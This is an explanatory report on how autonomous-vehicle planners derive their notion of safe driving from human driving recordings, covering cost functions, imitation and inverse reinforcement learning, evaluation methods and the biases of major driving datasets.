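# Human driving data as the standard of safe behaviour in autonomous vehicle planning

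## What a driving planner has to be told about safety

An autonomous vehicle's software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into steering, braking and acceleration. One part of that software, the planner, chooses a trajectory, which specifies the vehicle's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. The planner has no built-in definition of danger, so engineers have to define which trajectories are acceptable and which of those are better. They often derive the definition from recordings of people driving.

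*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route planning (the way to the destination), behaviour planning (whether to follow, change lane or yield) and trajectory planning (the exact motion that carries out the behaviour). Many recent systems replace these layers with a single neural network that turns camera images into a plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that these systems still usually output a trajectory, because engineers can check whether it avoids collisions, is comfortable and stays on the road.

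### Candidates, costs and constraints

Suppose a car is driving on a two-way street with one lane in each direction and double white lines down the middle, solid on the car's side. A van is parked in its lane. The car could squeeze past within the lane with a few centimetres to spare, or cross the line and leave the van a metre of room. An oncoming car is 120 metres away, approaching at 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h). Crossing the line, passing the van and returning takes 30 metres, or five seconds at 6 metres per second, and the oncoming car covers 65 metres in that time. When the passing car is back in its lane, the two cars are 25 metres apart and 1.3 seconds from meeting.

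In such a scene, a common kind of planner generates many candidate trajectories and chooses among them. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) used a small set of 91 candidates, which combined seven sideways positions with thirteen speeds between 0 and 24 metres per second. In the street with the van, a set like that would include stopping behind it, creeping past inside the lane, and crossing the line at various speeds.

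The planner needs two kinds of instruction. A constraint rules out a candidate trajectory, however attractive it is otherwise. A cost function gives each remaining candidate a number, lower being better. The planner in *Mosaic* (2026) uses both. It filters out unsafe trajectories and scores the rest between 0 and 1 on time to collision (how long until two road users would meet if both carried on as they are), progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2. The cost is the negative of the total score.

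Some invented scores show how much hangs on the weights. Let waiting behind the van score 1 for time to collision, 0 for progress and 1 for comfort, and let going now score 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The weighted sums are 9 for waiting and 10.1 for going, so the car goes. With a progress weight of 3 instead of 5, going drops to 8.1 and the car waits. Nothing in the street has changed. (*Mosaic* also marks down candidates that stand still, which tilts the choice further towards going.)

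The line between cost and constraint is less firm in practice than in the definitions. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. Every other rule, including collision avoidance, is a "soft constraint". The planner may break it by some amount *s* but incurs a penalty proportional to *s*², which is steepest in the safety tier. In this report's terms, collision avoidance is therefore a high cost, not a constraint. Rules are softened because strict constraints can leave a planner with no valid plan. Rezaee and Yadmellat's planner found no valid trajectory in about 1.6% of their test cases.

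### Why hand-written rules run out

A planner that has to pass a van needs to be told how its rules rank as well as what they are, because the rules can conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) work through a similar scene with four candidate paths in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. The first path ends at the obstacle, the second stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle, and the other two cross the lane boundary and leave enough room. Four rules apply: do not get blocked, stay in lane, keep clear of obstacles, and keep the path short. If staying in lane outranks clearance, the best path is the one that passes too close. If clearance outranks staying in lane, the best is the shorter of the two that cross the boundary.

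The numbers in the rules are as hard to set as the order of the rules. Rezaee and Yadmellat give the example of a fixed minimum gap for passing a parked vehicle, which works on most streets but leaves the planner stuck on a narrow one. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from data, so that a car adapts to local driving habits while the rules that protect life keep the highest priority.

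Traffic law only partly specifies how a car should drive. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes traffic rules as often fuzzy and open to interpretation. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), a manual analysis of all 307 rules in the UK Highway Code, found that a car that follows the rules to the letter may sometimes look odd to other road users. When two "should" rules conflict, the vehicle has to choose between them. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), only the rules that contain "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rest directly on legislation. Most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, in terms that people know how to apply but machines may not. For instance, a driver at a stop line has to "wait for a safe gap in the traffic", but the rule doesn't define that gap in metres or seconds.

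*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls the space of possible driving situations effectively unbounded, and describes engineers spending years on special rules for rare cases that people handle by intuition. Recorded driving seems to offer a way around writing such rules. A thousand recordings of drivers encountering a parked van show what each driver did where the rules give no answer, including how much room they left, how long they waited and which gap they took.

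### Copying, inferring and scoring

Engineers put such recordings to three uses, and a single project may combine them.

The most direct way to use human driving data is to copy the driver's actions. In imitation learning, a model learns to drive from recordings of human driving, called demonstrations. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) define in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* as ordinary supervised learning. Given *N* recorded pairs of a situation *s* and the driver's action *a*, training adjusts the model π to minimise the average error between π(*s*) and *a*. If the recorded driver pulled out around a van, the model learns to pull out in similar scenes. Guan and colleagues call imitation the dominant source of training signal in the systems they survey. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe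 it as the usual first stage, after which developers refine the model with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward.

A recording can also be evidence of what the driver was weighing up. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) keeps the planner that generates candidates and selects one, but instead of tuning the cost function by hand, it chooses the weights that bring the selected trajectory as close as possible to the human one. In the invented scores above, with the other two weights fixed, going beats waiting only if the weight on progress is above 3.9, so a driver's choice to go or wait is evidence of whether their weight is above or below 3.9. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it assumes that drivers choose roughly what is best by their own standards. Engineers can also infer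 constraints from recordings. Rezaee and Yadmellat let their planner propose its best trajectory, and labelled it forbidden if it was too unlike anything in the recordings.

The last use of human driving data is to test the finished planner by measuring how far its plan is from the recorded trajectory, for example as an average distance in metres. Guan and colleagues object that a recorded trajectory is one driver's choice in one history of interactions, not a universal optimum. A planner will score badly if it waits for an oncoming car when the recorded driver went, or the reverse.

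Hajieghrary and colleagues ran their planner through 150 recorded scenarios and compared it with a replay of the human driver. On sixteen safety and traffic rules that make no reference to the recording, the planner trailed the replay by an average of 0.04 percentage points, though it did worse by two to three points on a few of them, such as the speed limit. It trailed by 10.1 points on the two rules that measure closeness to the recorded path, so most of its apparent deficit came from departing from the human's path.

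Using the same recordings for training and scoring also risks rewarding a planner for copying the drivers' mistakes. If the recorded drivers pass parked vans too quickly, a planner that copies them will do the same and still get an excellent score.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

Scoring a planner against a recording is usually an open-loop test. The planner produces one plan for a recorded situation, and the tester compares that plan with the recording without executing it. In a closed-loop test, a simulator repeatedly moves the vehicle along the plan and gives the planner the resulting situation to plan from. Small errors can then add up and carry the vehicle into situations unlike those the planner learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. An open-loop test cannot show whether the planner recovers from such errors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*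 (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic evidence that open-loop trajectory scores do not predict closed-loop performance.

A closed-loop simulator needs other road users, and the easiest source is again the recording. In log replay, they repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the vehicle under test. The closed-loop benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) uses log replay to make traffic realistic and repeatable. But the replayed traffic can stop being realistic once the planner departs from what the recorded driver did. If the driver went round the van but the planner waits, the car that followed the driver past in the recording runs into the back of the waiting vehicle.

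Log replay, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot react to the test vehicle, often produces collisions that are not the planner's fault. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, tested four planners in scenes rebuilt from real recordings, and 39 to 47% of the log replay runs ended in a collision. In 195 of 656 runs, there was a collision that was not the planner's fault, nearly always a rear-end collision. When the other vehicles could brake for the test vehicle, the 195 fell to 9. Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139, a change within statistical noise. A raw collision count from log replay is clearly a poor measure of a planner's safety, although Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

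### What "safe" can mean

Whether it is safe to pull out around the van with 1.3 seconds to spare depends on which of five meanings "safe" has.

"Safe" may mean *typical*. If nine in ten recorded drivers go in a given situation, a planner trained by imitation learns to go, and a score based on distance from the recorded driving counts waiting as an error. But typical driving can be unlawful, sometimes because strict obedience would be absurd. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle on a French road with a continuous line. Strict obedience would keep it there, perhaps for hours. A human driver waits a while, checks the opposite lane and crosses the line.

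What counts as *lawful* also varies by country. In the UK, Rule 129 of the Highway Code, reproduced in the official bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, allows a driver to cross the solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary, "provided the road is clear". The driver has to judge whether a road with a car 120 metres away is clear. Even where crossing is allowed, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives nobody the right of way and advises giving way whenever that can help to avoid an incident. Some regulation also sets its own standard, that of a careful and competent driver who is better than average.

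A third meaning is that *a collision is still avoidable*. When the car pulls out, it can still brake and move back in behind the van, but by halfway past it no longer can. *DriveFoundry* (2026) contains a similar annotated scene, with a heavy vehicle and two workers at the roadside, and considers what happens if the heavy vehicle pulls out just as the car draws level. The passing space shrinks, and an oncoming road user may block the escape. A manoeuvre that most drivers make every day can therefore lead to a position where a collision is unavoidable. Conversely, few drivers ever stop in the wrong lane 100 metres ahead of slow traffic, yet a collision there is easy to avoid.

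Some tests instead use human approval as the measure. The WOD-E2E benchmark, described by Guan and colleagues, adds people's ratings of driving in rare scenes to the usual comparison with the recording. This improves on distance scores because raters can accept a good plan that no recorded driver chose. But each rating reflects a person's impression of a single scene. A rater may like a smooth, decisive pass and be irritated by a long wait behind the van, regardless of the risk in each.

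That leaves *low crash risk*, which can be judged only over many repetitions. If going now ends in a crash once in 100,000 passes, almost every recording of it will show a success. It will be typical, a collision will nearly always have been avoidable, and raters will have little to object to. Yet a fleet that makes 100,000 such passes a day will average one crash a day. Recordings are least informative about crash risk because, as Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *SaFeR*, collision-prone interactions are rare in ordinary driving data.

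### Three senses of "feasible"

Papers also use the word "feasible" in different senses. *FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a trajectory feasible if the vehicle can physically follow it and stays on the drivable area. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates from recordings how likely a change of state is under human driving, and calls the more likely changes more feasible. Cui and colleagues call a state feasible if the vehicle can, in theory, still avoid a collision from there.

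These definitions can disagree about the same manoeuvre. A gentle swing into the path of an oncoming car 20 metres away is feasible by Wang and colleagues' definition, because the curve is easy and the wheels stay on the road, but infeasible by the other two. Drivers hardly ever make an emergency swerve onto the verge, and it leaves the drivable area, but if it saves everyone, the state it starts from is feasible by Cui and colleagues' definition.

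From here on, a *feasible state* is one from which some sequence of actions still avoids a collision. A *typical state* is one that resembles those common in the recordings, whether or not it is safe. A *physically drivable* trajectory is one that stays within the limits of steering, tyres and engine.

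## Choosing the recordings and checking what drivers do in them

Engineers have to choose recordings before they can learn a cost function or a constraint from human driving. Every available dataset leaves out some drivers, some conditions and nearly all dangerous moments.

### Who drives, and what the sensors record

Engineers can film traffic from above, record it from a developer's test vehicles, or put instruments in volunteers' cars. The table compares five widely used datasets. The figures for the two filmed from above come from *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018). Those for the other three come from *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), and *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to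 crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022).

| Dataset | Who drives | Instruments | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD (Germany, 2017–18) | Everyone who passed six motorway sites | Drone camera | 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 km |
| NGSIM, motorway part (California, 2005–06) | Everyone who passed two sites | Cameras on tall buildings | 9,206 vehicles, 5,071 km |
| nuPlan (three US cities and Singapore) | A robotaxi developer's staff | Laser scanners and cameras on the car | 1,282 hours |
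| Waymo Open Motion Dataset (several US cities, before 2021) | Waymo's vehicles, partly driving themselves, and the traffic around them | Sensors on the car | 103,354 clips of 20 seconds, about 574 hours |
| SHRP2 (United States) | 3,247 volunteers | Radar, cameras and motion sensors in the car | Almost 80 million km |

Drivers hardly ever notice a drone, so highD comes close to natural driving. Its average position error is below 3 centimetres in each direction. But the camera covers only about 420 metres of road, and a typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds, which is too short to show whether a driver who follows too closely does so habitually. The team flew only by day, in sunny and windless weather. Trucks make up 23% of the vehicles, whereas a road sensor near one of the sites counted 13.3% over a year, according to Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019), in *Highway traffic data*.

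NGSIM, which the US Department of Transportation collected for traffic simulation, has much worse measurements. Its raw tracks contain collisions that never happened and accelerations that no car can reach, partly because the software stitched together images from several cameras. Krajewski and colleagues, who report these faults, had a rival dataset to promote, but the earlier analyses they cite had found them too.

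For nuPlan, the developer told its staff to drive naturally and safely along known routes. It left out night and heavy rain because they would have degraded the measurements. The traffic light colours are guesses based on how vehicles moved. A light is labelled green if vehicles were crossing the junction, and red if they were slowing or waiting. This method could label a light green when a lone driver ran a red light, so nuPlan is a poor source for counting red-light running.

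The Waymo dataset has a more basic problem as a source of human demonstrations, because the recording vehicle's trajectory largely reflects Waymo's driving software from before 2021. A team that learns from that trajectory is copying an old planner. The human drivers are in the surrounding traffic. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that Waymo selected the clips for interactions between road users, so they aren't a fair sample of that traffic.

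Zhang and colleagues checked the Waymo data against footage of driverless taxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. They compared how vehicles pulled away at traffic lights, followed other vehicles and changed lanes. In all three, the Phoenix behaviour fell outside the range in Waymo's data, which had too few abrupt decelerations and too few short time headways (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed). Smoothing is one likely cause. Waymo's software estimates each position from later frames as well as earlier ones, which removes noise but can also make a sudden stop look more gradual. However, the taxis' software had also changed since 2021, and Phoenix is only one city, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of smoothing.

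SHRP2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, is the only one of the five that follows ordinary drivers through whole journeys, with a camera pointed at the driver's face. The volunteers knew about the equipment, which may have changed how they drove. The radar data have gaps and sometimes mix up vehicles. Researchers also need a licence to use the detailed recordings.

### How rare the decisive moments are

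Most recorded driving contains nothing difficult. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for hard scenes, such as roadworks, objects on the road and vehicles cutting in. Hand-written rules and AI models that interpret images narrowed the logs to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the original driving. The true share is probably higher, since the reviewers saw only what the automatic search had found. The figure also measures how unusual a scene is more than how dangerous it is, since it includes scenes such as a flock of birds on the road.

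Hard braking is rare too. Kruber and colleagues found that 0.9% of the vehicles in highD braked harder than 1.5 m/s² while in view. Only 15 of 110,381 braked harder than 4 m/s², which is well short of an emergency stop. Crashes are rarer still. SHRP2 captured 125 rear-end crashes in 3,958 years of participants' driving, or about one every 32 years of driving.

Filling the gap with a bell curve fitted to ordinary driving can lead to severe underestimates of how often extreme behaviour occurs. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the usual spread around that prediction. They then counted how often real vehicles deviated from the prediction by more than five standard deviations. Under a bell curve, this should happen about once in 1.7 million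 observations. Averaged over their datasets, it happened about 71,000 times as often.

Chen and colleagues propose a different curve, |σ| = *a*(δ^*k* − 1), where δ is the share of observations that deviate by more than σ standard deviations. Engineers fit *a* and *k* to each dataset. At one highD site the fitted values are *a* = 2.21 and *k* = −0.223, so about 0.5% of observations lie beyond five standard deviations.

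Some of those extremes may be measurement errors, because a tracking fault can look like violent driving. Kruber and colleagues manually checked the 36 highD vehicles that seemed to come within 0.8 seconds of a collision. Five were recognition errors, and nearly all the others were changing lanes, often with paths that no longer overlapped. The most extreme values in a dataset therefore most need checking against the video.

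### How researchers find near-crashes, and which drivers they miss

Because crashes are scarce, researchers also collect near-crashes, in which a driver avoided a collision only by a sudden evasive manoeuvre. Finding them by watching 80 million kilometres of video would be impractical. In the usual method, described in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), software flags moments when the driver brakes hard or another vehicle comes unusually close, and trained reviewers classify them. In many studies, drivers can also press a button to mark an event.

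The 100-Car Study, an earlier US study with instrumented cars, used several such triggers. One flags any acceleration or braking of at least 0.6 g (about 6 metres per second squared). Others flag weaker manoeuvres if the time to collision is 4 seconds or less. Kruber and colleagues applied a selection of these triggers to highD and got at most 17 hits among 110,381 vehicles. They note that this approach favours events in which the driver was aware of the danger.

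Hard-braking triggers miss two important kinds of driver: those who see brake lights far ahead and ease off the accelerator, and those who are looking at a phone when the car ahead slows but avoid a crash because it speeds up again in time. The early reaction would be an excellent demonstration and the phone use is clear evidence of risk, but neither causes a spike in the acceleration data. The near-crashes these triggers capture therefore over-represent drivers who noticed late and braked hard.

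A search for inattentive drivers who fail to brake also finds many who have chosen not to. Kruber and colleagues also tried a rule that flags vehicles with a time to collision of 1.75 seconds or less and no braking. It flagged 210 vehicles, but 186 of them changed lanes within two seconds, so most of the drivers were probably about to overtake.

After the triggers have picked out events, researchers narrow the selection further. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the driver models in a UN regulation using events from a set of 685 in SHRP2 in which another vehicle had moved into the driver's path. Reviewers had time for 209 of these, and 38 remained in the final analysis. The removed events included those with poor video, those on curved roads, and those in which the driver steered instead of braking or distraction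 played a part. Each exclusion made sense for that test, but the remaining 38 events provide little evidence about how distracted drivers behave or when people swerve.

### Can ordinary driving replace crash data?

If real crashes are scarce, engineers might simulate them from ordinary driving. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe tested this for rear-end crashes on motorways. They took moments from highD in which the vehicle ahead braked, and replaced the following driver with one who never reacts, as if asleep, which produced 378 simulated crashes. They made another 131 in the same way from SHRP2 near-crashes and compared both sets with reconstructions of 134 real crashes on German motorways.

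The real crashes were much more severe. The two vehicles' speeds differed by no more than 10 km/h at the start of the event in 89% of the highD cases and 75% of the SHRP2 cases, but in only 13% of the real crashes. The artificial crashes came from one car following another at a similar speed, whereas many real ones happen when a fast car comes up behind a slow or stationary one. Olleja reports that in more than half of the real crashes, the vehicle ahead did not slow down at all.

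The difference changes the result of a safety test. A basic automatic emergency braking system failed to prevent 22 of the 134 real crashes (16%), 12 of the 131 from SHRP2 (9%) and 11 of the 378 from highD (3%). An engineer who relied on highD would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than five.

The near-crashes did better on timing, because the interval between the first braking and the collision was similar to that in the real crashes. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe conclude that near-crashes can supplement crash data if researchers use them with care. The datasets are not strictly comparable, because the German crash database includes only crashes with a suspected injury, and the SHRP2 events come from another country and from all kinds of road. But neither difference explains why highD, which was filmed on German motorways, contains so few cars closing in at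 high speed. Hours of smooth car-following therefore give a planner almost no examples of approaching a stationary queue at 120 km/h.

### Thin margins and broken rules

Ordinary driving is also less careful than its low crash rate suggests. In Germany, the recommended headway is 1.8 seconds and drivers can be fined for keeping less than 0.9 seconds, according to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At 120 km/h, 0.9 seconds is a gap of 30 metres. Kruber and colleagues found that 31% of the vehicles in highD had a headway below 0.9 seconds at least once while in view.

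Some of these drivers were not to blame, since a vehicle that cuts in shortens the gap for the driver behind. A stricter count includes only vehicles that averaged more than 30 km/h and kept a gap below 0.9 seconds for at least a second. By that count the share is 12.6%, and 8.6% kept such a gap for more than five seconds. These shares are based on about 14 seconds of recording per vehicle. Over a whole journey, the share of drivers who follow too closely at some point can only be higher.

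Drivers adjust their glances away from the road when the gap ahead is short, but not enough to offset the added crash risk. Olleja and co-authors studied more than 6,000 hours of driving and combined drivers' glances with simulated crashes. At a gap of 0.7 seconds, these adjustments cut the estimated crash risk by about 25%, but the risk was still far higher than at longer gaps. Drone footage can't show these adjustments because it doesn't record where drivers are looking.

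A learning system can easily turn such habits into a target. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control* scored headways by how common they were in 1,341 car-following events from NGSIM, so the best scores went to headways of around 1.3 seconds, half a second less than the German recommendation. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a similar average headway, 1.42 seconds, for highway drivers elsewhere. Whether a planner should copy this behaviour is a separate question, but its developers should at least know when it does.

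The same datasets are poorly suited to measuring speeding. Only two of the six highD sites had a speed limit. The NGSIM motorways had a limit of 105 km/h, but traffic was so dense that no vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h. A planner trained on the NGSIM data would be learning from drivers who all kept to the limit but had no chance to exceed it.

Incomplete stops at stop signs are hard to identify for a different reason, which is that doing so depends on measuring very low speeds. In highD's stop-and-go traffic, some stationary vehicles appear to roll backwards at up to 1 km/h. With errors of that size, a strict test for zero speed would count some full stops as rolling ones. Smoothing the data can also make a brief stop look like a slow roll. Engineers need to know the measurement error near zero before they set the speed threshold, and they need a map of the stop signs.

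### Whose driving to keep

Keeping every driver in the dataset gives the most faithful picture of traffic, which is useful for predicting what other road users will do. But a planner that learns by imitating those drivers will also learn from the ones who tailgate. Engineers can instead screen the drivers, use professionals, or rely on recordings from their own vehicles.

Screening drivers by crash record works poorly because, at SHRP2's rate of one rear-end crash in 32 years of driving, a year without a crash is weak evidence that a driver is safe. Screening by behaviour is more informative, but it can remove the wrong recordings. For example, deleting every highD vehicle whose headway fell below 0.9 seconds would remove 31% of the vehicles, including some whose drivers restored the gap after another vehicle cut in, which a planner should learn to do. It would also remove much of the busy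 traffic, because headways shrink as traffic flow rises (correlation −0.94). The remaining drivers would look careful partly because they drove in lighter traffic.

Engineers can judge a driver better over many journeys, comparing drivers under similar conditions, for example by their headway at a given speed and traffic density. SHRP2 makes this possible because it follows each person for a long time. In highD, engineers can screen only clips. With either dataset, someone has to decide what counts as good driving before the learning starts, so the standard no longer comes from the data alone.

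Professional drivers avoid some of this. The nuPlan team used only recordings of its own staff driving manually, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that recordings with some automated driving may lead a planner to imitate less desirable behaviour. But company drivers may have had special training and often follow set routes, so they don't represent the public. They may also meet fewer of the situations that tired or hurried people get into. Other road users can also behave differently around a car covered in sensors.

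A developer's own automated fleet is the cheapest source of large amounts of data, and its recordings match the sensors and roads that the planner will use. However, the new planner then learns from the old software's driving. If that software waited too long at junctions, the planner learns to do the same, and the recordings contain no better example. Engineers can reduce the problem by labelling every stretch as manual or automated and learning only from the manual ones, but this may remove many of the hard scenes from a dataset that mixes the two kinds of driving, as WOD-E2E does.

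### Why more data helps so slowly with rare cases

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that recording more driving helps with rare situations much more slowly than one would expect. They wrote the article for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and it ends by pointing readers to the company's own way of avoiding the problem, but the argument can be checked without trusting the company.

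Suppose one kind of scene makes up a share *p* of the training examples. After *T* training steps, it has appeared about *pT* times. Each time, the correction pushes the model in the same direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to *pT*.

Meanwhile, common scenes produce noise. If half the recorded drivers wait behind a parked van and half go round it, a model that gives each choice a 50% chance is already right, but each recording still pushes it towards what that driver did. These pushes cancel on average, but like the steps of a random walk they leave a drift that grows with √*T*. In a model with *d* input dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of each push affects what the model has learned about the rare scene. The noise is therefore about √(*T*/*d*), and the ratio of signal to noise is *p*√(*Td*). This ratio reaches 1 when *T* is about 1/(*dp*²).

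A scene that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training, although it would appear equally often with only ten times as much. The total training required depends on how many kinds of rare scene there are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^β. With β = 2, the required training grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the share of driving that the model has not yet learned, so halving ε takes 16 times as much training. With β = 1.25, very rare scenes make up more of the driving. The required training then grows as 1/ε¹⁰, and halving ε takes 1,024 times as much.

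The calculation is for a simple artificial case, a network with a single hidden layer and rare scenes whose answers are arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help with the next. Real scenes have more in common, and what a model learns from braking for a mattress on the road probably helps it with a sofa. The calculation also assumes that each scene appears in training as often as it occurs on the road. Engineers can raise *p* by showing rare scenes more often, which is one reason to search the logs for them, but repeating 20 clips doesn't turn them into 2,000 different situations. The argument is a good reason not to simply collect more of the same driving, but engineers can't use it to predict how much data a real planner needs.

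### Checks to run before learning

- Label each stretch of driving as manual or automated, and find out what instructions and routes the drivers had.
- Compare a sample of tracks with the video, starting with the most extreme values. Look for overlapping vehicles, impossible accelerations and vehicles that roll backwards.
- Plot headways by speed and traffic density, and count the vehicles below the legal threshold.
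- Measure speeding only where traffic flows freely and the limit is known. For stop signs, report the lowest speed reached as well as the share of full stops.
- Count separate events as well as hours: hard braking, vehicles cutting in, and fast approaches to slow or stationary traffic.
- Watch a random sample of what each trigger or screening rule rejected.
- List the weather, times of day and road types that are missing, and compare them with the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

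## Learning a cost function from the trajectories drivers chose

Once engineers have chosen their recordings, they can use them to set the weights in a cost function. They first describe each candidate trajectory by a few measurable quantities, called features, such as how long it takes, how hard it brakes and how close it comes to other road users. The cost of a trajectory τ is then a weighted sum:

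*C*(τ) = *w*₁*f*₁(τ) + *w*₂*f*₂(τ) + …

Here each *f* is a feature and each *w* is its weight. Engineers choose the features, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights. Many papers use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Most later work builds on maximum-margin planning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, two methods from robotics.

### Making the recorded trajectory the cheapest

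*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addressed route planning for outdoor robots. Designers could easily point to a good path, but found it hard to write down costs that would make a robot take it. The method searches for cost weights that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than every alternative, by at least the alternative's loss *L*, which measures how far it departs from the demonstration. A simple loss counts the places that the alternative visits and the demonstrator did not. The required difference in cost therefore grows as the alternative departs further from the demonstration.

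Usually no set of weights meets all these requirements, so the method makes the shortfall as small as possible. If *h* is the human's trajectory in a recording, the simplest version minimises

average of [*C*(*h*) − min over τ of (*C*(τ) − *L*(τ, *h*))] + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

The part in square brackets is zero if the human's trajectory beats every alternative by the required margin. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Training repeats three steps:

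1. For each recording, find the rival *r*, the trajectory with the lowest *C* − *L*. It is cheap under the current weights but unlike what the human did.
2. Compute the gradient, which is the average of *f*(*h*) − *f*(*r*), plus λ*w*.
3. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

If the rival trajectory brakes harder than the human did, the update increases the penalty for hard braking. Finding the rival trajectory is an ordinary planning problem, so engineers can use a planner they already have.

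Ratliff and colleagues trained their planner on two sets of example paths from the same map. One set kept to the road, and the other seemed meant to stay out of sight. On another part of the map, the planner behaved quite differently depending on which set it had learned from.

Engineers can also add knowledge that the examples lack. They can increase the loss for states they consider bad, which forces a larger margin there, or require one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

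### Turning costs into probabilities

Drivers in the same situation do different things, which is a problem for a method that tries to make every recorded choice the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum-margin planning has trouble when no single cost function makes the recorded behaviour clearly better than all the alternatives. This often happens because people are inconsistent or the features leave out something people were responding to.

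In their method, a costly trajectory is unlikely but not impossible:

*P*(τ) = exp(−*C*(τ)) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of exp(−*C*) over all the alternatives, so the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features of the recordings. This one has the highest entropy, which means it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

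Training maximises the sum of log *P*(*h*) over the recordings. The gradient for each weight is, per recording,

average feature under the model − average feature in the recordings

If the model brakes hard more often than the drivers did, training increases the weight on hard braking. Training has converged when the model's average for each feature matches the drivers' average.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of driving. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. Maximum-margin planning reached 75.3%, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4%. The differences are statistically significant, but choosing streets is a much simpler problem than choosing a position and speed several times a second.

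Matching averages also has the weakness that a planner can get the average braking right while braking hard where the human braked gently and gently where the human braked hard. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* avoids this by matching trajectories. It uses the same exponential formula only so that the result changes gradually with the weights, which makes the best weights easier to find.

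### What the learned cost measures

Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers pass a cyclist closely and 20% leave more room, and that these are the only two options. In the maximum-entropy formula, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference in cost:

*P*(close) / *P*(wide) = exp(*C*(wide) − *C*(close)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The learned cost of the close pass is therefore lower by ln 4, or about 1.39. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) derives the same relation for single actions, where the difference in long-term value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

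This calculation does not include injury risk. As long as drivers make the same choices, the answer is 1.39 whether close passes injure one cyclist in a million or one in a thousand. The 80:20 split reflects the drivers' caution, but also their hurry, their errors in judging distance, and the fact that the cyclist would bear most of the harm.

The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost, so it passes closely every time, even though one driver in five did not. To change that, engineers have to add more than 1.39 to the cost of a close pass or forbid close passes. Kalweit and colleagues take the second approach in simulated lane changes. They train on unconstrained driving, then allow only actions that satisfy limits they set themselves.

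Maximum-margin planning also assigns the close pass a lower cost, but the difference in cost is not the same. If the loss is 1 for choosing the option the driver did not choose, and we ignore the penalty on large weights, the average shortfall is smallest when the cost of the close pass is exactly 1 lower. This difference does not reflect how divided the drivers were. It is 1 whether 51% or 99% of them passed closely, whereas the maximum-entropy method would give differences of 0.04 and 4.60.

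### Why many cost functions fit the same driving

Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a person's exact weights an ill-posed problem. For example, if all the weights are zero, every trajectory costs the same, so whatever the driver did was optimal. Both methods rule out that solution, but they can't separate features that always occur together.

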